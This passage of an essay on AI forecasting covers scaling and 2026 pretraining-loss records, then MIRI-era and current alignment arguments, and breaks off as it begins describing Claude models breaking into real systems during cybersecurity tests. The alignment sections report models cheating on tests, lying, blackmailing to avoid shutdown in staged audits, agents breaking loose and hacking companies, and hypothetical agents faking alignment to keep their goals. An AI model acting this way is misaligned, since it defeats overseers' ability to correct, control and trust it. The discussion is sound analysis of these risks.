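This makes it hard to divide the credit. Davidson (2026) gives an example with made-up numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A design called a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each token, might save 10% of the computation when training uses 10^20 operations but make training four times as efficient at 10^25. If researchers invent the design and their company then buys 100,000 times as much computation, the fourfold gain needed both the design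 and the computers, so there is no clear way to split it between them.

Training text also improved, which makes the effect of scale harder to isolate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of published model designs and public text collections, with one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, because loss is not a fair way to compare models trained on different text. Over the six years, better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025, the builders of such collections were searching the whole web and training a program to pick the pages most likely to improve a model.

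Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations per model, about four million times fewer than Meta used for Llama 3.1. They warn that careful selection of training text may matter less for large models, which have room for poor text as well as good. They also think efficiency alone is the wrong way to judge the new designs. Much of the research on design aimed to keep large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory, so it mainly let developers use more computation.

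On this evidence, scale was necessary and probably contributed more than any other factor, but it worked only with methods that could make use of it. Google's 2007 n-gram model was trained on two trillion tokens, but n-grams were the wrong method. The claim that scale and general learning methods would succeed is right if it includes methods nobody had invented when the forecaster was writing, but anyone who expected the methods of 1990 or 2005 to be enough was wrong.

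### The drop in 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its own record of loss. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a huge amount of text. Mahoney had proposed this connection in 1999, and Pachocki uses it to explain how OpenAI's products work.

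The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the losses: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. These perplexities can't be compared with GPT-3's 5.6, because code is more predictable than prose.

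Two days later the evaluation group METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the earlier rate and less than eight months at the later one.

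The comparison is dramatic partly because earlier progress was so poor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He cautions that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during this period, which the chart may not correct for, and that the test sample was small. He also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve might be an artefact, though he doubts that it is.

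We can't tell from the record whether the loss fell because of scale or new ideas. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training computation instead of dates on the horizontal axis. Using the exponent from the GPT-3 formula, about 43 times the computation would lower the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 without new ideas. This is only a rough estimate because the exponent comes from older models and ordinary web text, but a large company could have added that much computation in three years.

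In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers an explanation that involves both ideas and computing power. OpenAI had reportedly failed to train larger base models for two years, while its researchers kept having ideas and the company kept buying computers. When it solved the training problems, around March 2026, it could use the accumulated ideas and computers at once. This would explain both the flat period and the sudden drop, and gw thinks we should accept another explanation only if it is better. If gw is right, we can infer little about next year from the rate since February, because a company can use up a backlog only once.

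Finding good ideas also takes computation, because researchers have to train models to test them. Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, treats progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45. If AI tools double the work researchers get done but the computation available for experiments stays the same, progress rises by only 46%. METR had credited AI itself with 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half after allowing for the extra computation the company would have bought for experiments.

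Loss also leaves out much of what makes recent models useful. Kaplan, who worked on scaling laws at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, published Anthropic's loss curve in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

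Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied models whose parameters anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, ability rose over time about half as fast as it did for the best open-weight models overall (the margin of error runs from 35% to 75%). This suggests that about half of recent progress in open-weight models came from something other than better text prediction. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to private models.

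Indexes of ability show a different pattern from loss. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company's rate has doubled only once, which looks more like a new method reaching two companies at different times than a general acceleration. The indexes also show no break in 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for this mismatch, which is that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers.

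### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for scale is "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay the computer scientist Richard Sutton published in March 2019. Sutton argues that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. He says this is satisfying and helps at first, but progress stalls, and eventually someone does better with a general method and more computation. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He names search and learning as the two general methods that keep improving with more computation.

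The essay came out a month after GPT-2, much too late to count as a forecast, and it doesn't mention language models. It is also a little unfair to the winners in speech recognition, since Jelinek's group spent years trying to get a grammar.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, replied within a week in "A Better Lesson". He argued that human ingenuity had moved to a different part of the work. Image-recognition networks succeeded partly because their designers had built in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. People also had to design each network and label its training examples. Brooks thought the growth of computing power was slowing, and that networks needing hundreds of watts were a poor substitute for a 20-watt brain.

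Some of these objections now look weaker. By 2020, networks without the built-in assumption could match older networks that had it if they were trained on enough pictures, and language models learned mostly from unlabelled text. Computing power for AI kept growing because companies built specialised chips and spent far more money. But Brooks was right that the ingenuity had moved to other parts of the work. Patel and Han's largest gain came from people working out which text to train on, which few people who quote Sutton would call a general method.

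Sutton himself doesn't see language models as a clear vindication of the bitter lesson. In September 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that they learn what a person would say, not what will happen in the world, and that they have no goal by which to judge whether an answer was good. He accepted that they use enormous amounts of computation, but thought they also rely on the human knowledge in their training text. He therefore expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another case of the bitter lesson.

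Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers partly achieves what Sutton wanted, because the model learns from its own attempts. But so far developers have applied it to networks already trained to predict text. "The Bitter Lesson" is awkward to use for prediction, because Sutton and his readers can disagree about whether the most successful AI systems to date are examples of it.

### The embryo of a computer that talks

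In July 1958 the US Navy and Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, presented the perceptron to reporters. Rosenblatt's program ran on an IBM 704 and learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right after about fifty tries. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the perceptron to lead to machines that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce themselves and be conscious. It also reported a prediction that later perceptrons would translate speech in one language into speech or writing in another.

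The first purpose-built perceptron was to have 400 light sensors and about 1,000 "association cells", compared with the ten billion cells the newspaper gave for a human brain. The reasoning resembles Sutskever's in 2014. A small network had learned something, and a brain is a very large network, so a large enough network should learn what people can.

A perceptron multiplies each input by an adjustable strength, adds the results and switches on if the total is above a threshold. When it makes a mistake, the learning rule adjusts the strengths to make that mistake less likely. But no amount of training can make it switch on only when exactly one of two lamps is lit. With neither lit, the total is zero and the perceptron must stay off, so the threshold, t, can't be below zero. Each lamp alone must switch it on, so both strengths must be above t. With both lamps lit, the total is then above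 2t, which is at least t, so the perceptron switches on when it should stay off.

Rosenblatt's association cells sat between the sensors and the adjustable connections, and a cell that happened to respond to both lamps would solve the problem. But the wiring to these cells was fixed and mostly random, and the learning rule couldn't improve it. Some patterns required cells that random wiring almost never produces. To tell whether an odd or even number of the 400 sensors was lit, for example, the machine would need at least one cell connected to all 400. More hardware would have added more random wiring, so researchers needed a way to train the earlier layers too. Most of them learned of a practical one only in 1986.

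Rosenblatt's forecast looks better now than it did in 1970. Machines now talk, see, write and translate speech using descendants of his network. He was right about learning and partly right about the mechanism, but the forecast took more than sixty years to come true, and he had no evidence about what would happen as his networks grew. If a government had taken the press conference seriously and paid for a perceptron a million times larger, it would have wasted its money.

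### A faster engine for logic

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry made a much more expensive bet in 1982, when it started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme led by the computer scientist Kazuhiro Fuchi. The project aimed to build computers with many processors working in parallel, which would run programs written as statements in logic. Such a program can work out everyone's grandparents from the rule "every parent of a parent is a grandparent" and a list of parents and their children, and many processors can search for the answer at once.

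The planners measured speed in logical inferences per second and aimed for between 100 million and a billion. They also expected great progress in language, and their early plans included a translation system with a 100,000-word vocabulary that would be 90% accurate, with people correcting the rest.

By 1992 the project had cost about 400 million dollars. It had built machines with up to 512 processors and reached roughly the lower end of its speed target, but it had produced nothing close to the translator. Meanwhile, ordinary computers had become fast enough that few customers wanted special machines for logic. The ministry offered the software free to anyone, but there was little demand.

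The engineers delivered most of what they had promised in hardware, but, as with Cyc, people still had to write the grammar, the dictionary and the facts. This problem was easy to miss because the project measured success in inferences per second, which can rise for ten years without improving translations.

"The Bitter Lesson" might not have prevented this mistake even if the Japanese could have read it in 1982. Logical inference is a kind of search, one of the two general methods Sutton recommends, and they planned to give it as much computing power as they could build. Sutton could object that they were also writing human knowledge into the machine, which he warns against, but one of his main examples, the chess program that beat the world champion in 1997, also contained a good deal of knowledge from grandmasters.

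In the successful cases, researchers had measured performance on the task they cared about at several scales and seen it keep improving. Banko and Brill did this for choosing between confusable words, and Kaplan and colleagues did it for predicting text. Rosenblatt had one small demonstration, and the Fifth Generation project measured the wrong thing. The successful methods also learned from text, and the supply of text could grow along with computing power.

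Even a good curve is not enough, since Och's curve for statistical translation was still rising when neural networks replaced the method. But a forecaster who asked for one would have avoided both failures above. Sutskever and colleagues had only the beginnings of such a curve in 2011, so their guess was admirable, but there was reason not to rely on it at the time.

### How many people would be right by luck

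Lists of people who foresaw the success of scale come from people who already know that it succeeded. *The Scaling Hypothesis* credits a few pioneers of neural networks with the idea and describes Moravec's dates as holding up. It also names Sutskever and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, as believers. Nobody in 2005 listed everyone with a theory about how machines would learn language, so readers can't tell how many people the successful forecasters were chosen from.

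Suppose 500 people publish a forecast, and none of them has any insight. Each picks one of five methods at random, such as logic, word counts or neural networks. Each also picks one of four things that will bring success, such as more computation or better linguistics, and one of five decades. The chance of getting all three right is

1/5 × 1/4 × 1/5 = 1/100

On average, five of the 500 will be right about everything, and the chance that nobody will be is less than 1%. If the list also includes people who got two of the three right, each person's chance of being on it rises from 1% to 12%, and it will have about 60 names. Each of those 60 could show a dated text that now looks remarkable.

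Suppose that five more people got everything right because they understood the subject. The strict list then has about ten names, and half of them are there by luck. The forecasts alone don't distinguish the two groups, so a reader has to look at the reasons each person gave or at what else they predicted. Someone who was lucky has only a 1% chance of getting everything right again on a new set of similar questions.

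Real forecasters don't choose at random, and many copy each other, so the true numbers could be larger or smaller. Someone who makes more forecasts is also more likely to get one right by luck, and admirers will quote that one. A person who makes ten unrelated guesses of this kind has almost a 10% chance of getting at least one completely right.

The problem is worse because people misremember what they predicted. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern recalls that people scoffed at the GPT-3 paper as a colossal waste of computation, and that half a year later researchers were saying they had predicted it all along and that anyone could have extrapolated it. Gwern, more candid than most, admits in the 2020 essay to having been highly sceptical of the scaling hypothesis in 2004, when it "smacked of numerology", and to having expected the curves to start bending before a model reached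 GPT-3's size.

The 2022 essay also provides the second test that a list lacks, because it makes many forecasts for the next two years and Gwern later marked them. Gwern correctly expected video generation to be the next kind of task these methods would succeed at, and suggested mathematics as a possible surprise. Gwern also thought the large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give ordinary users access to their models, but OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later and the others hurried to follow. Gwern calls this the most important wrong prediction in the essay. The technical forecasts did better than the one about how companies would behave, though Gwern did the marking.

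Lists of winners also leave out people who were right too early. Gwern describes rereading old papers with good ideas, such as training one model on both text and pictures, but too little data and computation to make them work. Other researchers then got better results by adjusting an older design. A fair list would include these early researchers, as well as Rosenblatt and the planners of the Fifth Generation, who also believed that a promising method mainly needed a bigger machine.

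## Early alignment forecasts that language models have tested

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody is checking it. Before 2015 a small group of writers, many of them at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), forecast that this would be very hard. Parts of their argument depended on how machines would acquire language and concepts, and language models have since tested those parts.

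### The burning building

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) imagines an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that makes whatever its user specifies come true. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't take English, so he shows it her photograph and specifies that she should end up as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls out of a window and breaks her neck.

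The argument built on such stories has four premises, and the first is that human values are complex. The user wants his mother alive, but also healthy, not traumatised and still in touch with her family. He would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but not the death of a stranger. Yudkowsky thought that all these judgements have a finite but very long description, and concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, added that philosophers have found repugnant consequences in every proposed moral theory.

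The second premise is that nobody can write these values down as rules, because every patch leaves a gap that needs another patch. Yudkowsky compared the attempt to programming arithmetic one fact at a time, entering that fifteen plus fifteen is thirty, then that fifteen plus sixteen is thirty-one. This closely resembles the case against hand-built grammar, and Cyc's staff had the same trouble when they forgot to enter that a statue has to keep its shape. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom pointed out that a programmer would have to define happiness using only the terms of a programming language. He thought people overlook how hard this is, as they do with seeing, because their brains do the work without their noticing.

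The third premise is that a powerful machine will pursue its goal, however badly that goal matches what people meant. Muehlhauser and Helm imagined a "Golem Genie" that enforces a moral theory exactly as stated. It would fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure if the theory said to maximise pleasure, or painlessly kill everyone if the theory said to minimise suffering. They assumed a machine with a utility function, a formula that gives a value to every possible state of the world, and explicitly set aside the reinforcement-learning programs of their day.

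The last premise is that small errors can be disastrous. In 2009 Yudkowsky gave the example of a machine that has all human values except the dislike of boredom, and so might fill the future with one excellent experience repeated forever. He developed the argument in a 2011 paper, where he recommended that a machine learn human values in detail. Katja Grace, who studies AI risk, replied in 2022 that human faces are complex too, and that a description without a nose is badly wrong. Yet networks trained on photographs generate faces with noses. Her example makes the premise less convincing for learned values than for written ones, though generating faces doesn't test whether learned values would hold up when a machine maximises them.

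### Smiles

People who gave up on writing grammar by hand usually concluded that machines should learn it from examples. In 2001, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed that machines learn values the same way. A machine would learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and its designers would then make human happiness its goal. Yudkowsky objected that it might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered that by the time such a machine could be built, it would recognise expressions better than people do and would "certainly not be fooled".

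Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, replied that examples fit too many concepts. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white pictures 256 pixels on a side, and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into smiles and non-smiles. Any realistic set of examples still fits a vast number of these divisions. He also told a story, which he said might not be true, of a network trained to find tanks in photographs. It learned to recognise clouds instead, because the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days.

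Like Miller and Chomsky's calculation about a child learning a billion parameters, this argument shows how many possibilities there are, but not which one a learner will choose. Yudkowsky knew that the choice depends on the learner's tendencies, but doubted that these would match what people want. Those tendencies have matched quite well for ordinary pictures and sentences, so Hibbard's forecast about recognition was largely right.

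Yudkowsky's worry still applies to unusual cases. In December 2014 Anh Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that a good image-recognition network would label with the greatest confidence. They found some that looked like television static, but that the network labelled as lions or other familiar things with more than 99% confidence. A machine trying to maximise the output of its own smile detector would be doing the same kind of search.

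Yudkowsky also argued that a perfect concept of a smile would not be enough, an objection that better recognition does not answer. A weak machine would make its programmers smile by pleasing them, but a powerful one could wire their faces into a permanent smile.

### GPT-4 as a judge of right and wrong

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (October 2023), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI should now think alignment is easier than it had thought before. He distinguished three problems: getting a machine to understand human values, to state them in a form that people can inspect and use, and to care about them. He agreed that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to fail at the first and had always thought the third was hard. But he argued that its researchers had also thought the second was hard, and that GPT-4 had nearly solved it. Anyone can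 ask GPT-4 whether an outcome they describe is good, and Barnett thought its answers were nearly as reliable as an ordinary person's.

Yudkowsky replied in the discussion below Barnett's essay that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. In his view, the complexity of values matters because it increases how much must go into the machine's preferences, which is a different and much harder task than putting it into the machine's knowledge. He compared progress on knowledge to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might use the bearings if anyone could build it, but they aren't the obstacle to building it.

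Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, argued that knowledge should be easier because reality "bites back" when a machine has false beliefs. A machine that reasons badly about chemistry will probably reason badly about economics too, but one with bad aims can still be excellent at both. *Complexity of value*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that finding the truth has a common core, so a machine that learns to do it on many problems should manage on unfamiliar ones, but that doing good has no such simple core.

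Some readers objected that training also corrects bad aims, since developers can penalise whatever behaviour they dislike. Bensinger answered with the example of a machine whose only aim is to calculate digits of pi. If it works out that pleasing its trainers will help it do this later, it will behave as well as a machine that shares their aims, and the penalties will not distinguish between the two. This is a good reply to anyone who treats good behaviour as proof of good aims, but it doesn't establish how often training produces such a machine.

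Another exchange was about whether GPT-4's judgement is useful. Someone summarised Barnett as saying that a program now needs only a short instruction telling it to call GPT and ask what is good. A critic pointed out that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others thought the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and doesn't know the situation, whereas a language model's grasp of values could be part of the same system that makes the decisions.

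Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, objected more narrowly that answering moral dilemmas as well as a person does is much easier than naming something a superintelligence could safely maximise. When Barnett asked him for a prediction, Soares said he didn't expect the next generation of models, if trained only on text from before 1990, to invent the indirect schemes that alignment researchers have proposed, such as having a machine do what people would want if they knew more. He admitted that this would only loosely test the point in dispute.

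### What the older texts support

Both sides cited what MIRI's researchers and their allies had written years earlier. The most relevant passages are below, including two from after 2015 that Barnett used.

| Year | Passage | Which side it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump has no mind and takes no English | Neither, because the story is about what a wish must contain |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky calls the "real problem" one of communicating categories such as "good" | Barnett |
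| 2008 | In the same essay, a machine with a perfect concept of a smile still does something terrible | MIRI |
| 2010 | Yudkowsky praises a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English" | Barnett, but only on when machines would understand language |
| 2012 | Muehlhauser and Helm's genie "recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values" | Barnett |
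| 2013 | Bensinger calls an essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" | MIRI |
| 2014 | Bostrom writes that a machine may understand that people meant something else and still pursue the goal in its code | MIRI |
| 2016 | Soares writes that safely extracting preferences from a model of a person would be "no easy task" | Barnett |
| 2017 | MIRI's research agenda states that a system able to work out the intended goals must also be built to pursue them | MIRI |

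MIRI's researchers are right that they did not invent the distinction between an AI knowing human values and caring about them after GPT-4 came out, since Bensinger and Bostrom both stated it in print before 2015. But Barnett is right that some of them also presented conveying human values as a central difficulty, and *Magical Categories* is hard to read any other way. In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to his 2007 essay, saying that it had never been about what a superintelligence could understand. The note is accurate, but it doesn't address Barnett's argument, because Barnett had explicitly said he was not accusing them of predicting that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values.

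They also wrongly expected that developers would have to specify an AI's values before it could understand them. In his 2013 essay, Bensinger considered telling a young AI to adopt good values once it was clever enough to understand them. He objected that someone would have to code that instruction into the machine before it could understand the words. Language models instead learn what people mean by *kind* or *honest* while learning to predict text, and developers shape their behaviour afterwards, partly with instructions in plain English.

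In an older comment about machines that only give advice, Yudkowsky asked what would make a program that suggests ways to rescue a grandmother from a fire mention that one plan destroys her music collection. Soares later agreed that GPT-3 already understood enough for problems like the burning building. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected machines to use language so well before they could match people at science. They were wrong about the order, though perhaps by only a few years, since models began producing groundbreaking mathematics within about six years of GPT-3.

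Yudkowsky counted the central role of language models as slightly good news, because people might be able to read some of a machine's reasoning. He thought the success of deep learning was much worse news, because nobody understands what goes on inside the networks. That worry is reasonable, but it is a different argument from the one about wishes. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on the idea that training gives machines strange drives of their own. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* takes that concern seriously but finds it less worrying than they do.

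A year after the dispute, Barnett restated his claim more simply. He wrote that around 2015, people on LessWrong commonly imagined that a general AI would follow its instructions to a literal and disastrous extreme, like a machine that is told to make paperclips and never stops. Language models usually do what the user meant, so this was a poor forecast of the systems that developers went on to build. Nobody has built a powerful machine that maximises a formula, so it is still unknown whether the forecast would hold for one.

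### Content or architecture

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the future of AI with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. They and colleagues later published the posts as a book. According to the reference page *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the two argued mainly over "foom", the idea that a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake everyone else. Whether this could happen depended partly on what makes a machine intelligent.

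Hanson thought intelligence was mostly content, meaning a large stock of knowledge and skills. In a post called "I Heart Cyc", he agreed with Lenat that researchers overrated architecture, the general design of a system, and that machines learned slowly because they knew so little. He dismissed as fantasy the idea that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence. During the debate, he looked for evidence against his view by asking a mailing list for the best critiques of Cyc as it then stood. Reed (2008), in *Seeking CYC critiques*, replied with an offer to explain the technology. If content matters most, many groups will accumulate it slowly and trade it with each other, so no one project should leap ahead.

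Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into architecture would matter most. He argued that human brains are built much like chimpanzees' brains, yet only humans went to the moon, so a modest change in design can make an enormous difference. On this view, a small team with the right ideas could overtake the world without much computing power. He considered Cyc a waste of Lenat's talent because its entries were only labels that had meaning only to the people who typed them.

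Hanson and Yudkowsky were each right about something the other dismissed. Language models needed a vast amount of content, as Hanson expected, and several companies improved them over several years. But developers fed that content as raw text into a fairly simple general architecture, which is almost exactly what he had called a fantasy. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc and right that one general design could learn many subjects, but wrong about how much computing power was needed and that a small team would be enough. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Quintin Pope points out that deep learning systems have improved more through larger models and more data than through changes to their design.

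In 2017 Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as some support for his view. This DeepMind program learned in a few days to play Go better than any person, starting with only the rules. Its success counts against the view that a machine first needs a store of human knowledge, at least in a game where a program can generate its own practice from the rules, which it could not do for language.

The dispute about foom is harder to score, because the people involved remember it differently. A contributor to *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026) recalls that before 2018 a fast takeoff meant an AI that improves itself within days or months, before anything comparable exists. People now say that this was only a possibility they hadn't ruled out. The gradual progress since GPT-2 counts against a fast takeoff if it was a forecast, but provides little evidence about whether one could still happen.

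### Yudkowsky's record

In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (June 2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel asked how much weight people should give to Yudkowsky's very high estimates of the risk from AI. He described Yudkowsky's forecasting record as fairly mixed at best and thought Yudkowsky tended to express dramatic views with too much confidence. As a young man, Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to threaten human extinction in the near future and had thought his own team could build a general AI before 2010. Garfinkel also cited Yudkowsky's later confidence that progress in AI would be sudden and concentrated in one place, and would need little computing power.

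Several people disputed that Yudkowsky's mixed record means he deserves no more deference than any other thoughtful person who has studied the subject, since he had taken the risk seriously decades before most researchers did. Garfinkel replied that being an unusually original thinker is different from giving reliable probabilities. One critic accepted that Yudkowsky might be overconfident, but argued that deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas deserve attention, since there are far too many to examine. In reflections added to the discussion of *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel wrote that in a second version he would either drop his overall claim about deference or defend it more explicitly.

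A simple calculation helps to separate confidence from direction. Suppose a forecaster says he is 95% sure of various things. A reader thinks it equally likely that he is well calibrated, so that 95% of these forecasts come true, or overconfident, so that only 60% do. The reader should therefore give his next forecast a probability of 77.5%. If it fails, the chance that he is well calibrated falls to

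0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40) = 1/9

and the forecast after that deserves about 64%. More failures would push this towards 60%, but under these assumptions they would never make his forecasts more likely to be false than true. A poor record is a reason to discount how sure someone is, and a weak reason to believe the opposite.

A failed forecast is stronger evidence against another forecast when the two share a premise. Yudkowsky's mistake about nanotechnology shows that he could be overconfident, but it is otherwise little evidence about alignment. His mistake about sudden progress is more relevant. If an AI went from harmless to unstoppable within days, its makers would have to get its goals right the first time, but gradual progress has let them study weaker systems and correct some of their faults. Bensinger's machine that wants digits of pi could fool its trainers whether AI arrives quickly or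 slowly, so Yudkowsky's errors about speed are no evidence against that part of the argument.

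## Today's alignment forecasts and the evidence behind them

Yudkowsky's record affects how much to trust his confidence, but readers still have to judge his current arguments, and his opponents', by the evidence behind them. Some current forecasts of how hard alignment will be start from general premises about powerful machines, while others start from test scores, models' past misbehavior, outside reviews or polls.

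### Four claims about any superintelligence

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares forecast that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at everything) with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted by the news site The Decoder). *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction that Yudkowsky and Soares helped to write, divides MIRI's case into steps.

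1. AI will not stop improving when it reaches human ability.
2. A superintelligence will very probably behave as if it had goals.
3. Those goals will very probably be the wrong ones.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.

They add that governments could still prevent the catastrophe with an aggressive enough response, so the forecast assumes nobody intervenes.

They support the first claim with the example of Go, where programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Their argument for the second is that a long, difficult job keeps producing unforeseen obstacles, and a machine that reliably gets past them is behaving as if it wants the result. Companies will build such machines because customers will pay for them.

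The argument for the third claim is that training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and many different goals can produce that behaviour. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food and so gave people a taste for sweetness. People then invented sweeteners with no energy in them. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without people who might switch the machine off, so the fourth claim doesn't depend on the machine being malicious.

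I find the claim about wrong goals the easiest to doubt.

 

Miller and Chomsky, and later Yudkowsky in *Magical Categories*, based their arguments on how many possibilities fit the same examples, but networks mostly settled on the right ones. More examples may still not correct a wrong goal, because a machine like the one Bensinger describes, whose only goal is to produce digits of pi, can behave well until training ends.

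A reader who gives each of the four claims a 90% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should put the conclusion at about 66%, which is alarming but well short of the certainty in the book's title. The argument also makes few predictions about machines weaker than a superintelligence, so little that happens before one exists can count against it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a one-year retrospective, recounts how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI and hacked other companies. These events are consistent with the book but also with much milder forecasts.

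### Audit scores

Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic, bases his views on measurements. In early 2025 he was nervous enough to write an internal memo. Developers had begun to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and the resulting models cheated on programming tests, lied, and in staged scenarios blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. By January 2026 he thought the memo had not held up well. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) describes the automated audits that changed his mind. An auditing model receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the tested model can prevent only by harming people, and tries to provoke bad behaviour. Another model then scores the transcript.

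Anthropic's scores improved a lot between May and September 2025 and again by November, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. Leike puts most weight on how simple the fixes were. His colleagues made some extra training examples and prompts to stop the blackmail and similar behaviour. The rate of such behaviour fell to essentially zero and stayed there in later models.

Leike doesn't think the work is finished. People can still read and understand what today's models produce, but with superhuman models he expects developers to be improving a score on "an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". He hopes to avoid tackling that problem directly by building a model that is as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it. People could check its work because they do this research themselves, and the model could then work out how to align a smarter one.

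Two months earlier, his colleague Evan Hubinger looked at much the same evidence and remained very worried. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) agrees that current models are mostly well aligned. He would probably trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, over those of a typical person. If alignment only requires removing easily detected faults, he expects developers to succeed, as engineers did with the steam engine. But he thinks alignment could be as hard as the Apollo programme, and that little evidence so far rules this out.

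Hubinger had set out three ways for training to go wrong in early 2024, with a probability that each would be a catastrophic problem.

| How a model could become misaligned | Chance of catastrophe, 2024 | What he thought in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on text alone produces a misaligned agent | 5–10% | Now 1–5%, since larger models have remained predictors of text |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | This has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
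| Reinforcement learning on long projects produces an agent with lasting goals of its own | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and almost untested |

A model that runs a company for years does better if it gathers money and influence. Hubinger argues that enough training on such work could create an agent with long-term goals, and that most such agents would fake good behaviour to keep training from changing their goals. Developers had done little such training by late 2025.

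Leike and Hubinger therefore disagree less about the measurements than about how far to extend them. Hubinger's lower figure for text prediction counts in his favour, because he and his co-authors argued in 2023 that this stage would probably be safe. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a blog post whose graphs illustrate intuitions rather than data, takes a position between them. It says that more capable models have also been better aligned, but that the improvement is too small given the higher stakes.

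### A malicious package

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. Each was told it had no internet access, but the outside company that set up the tests had mistakenly left the connection open.

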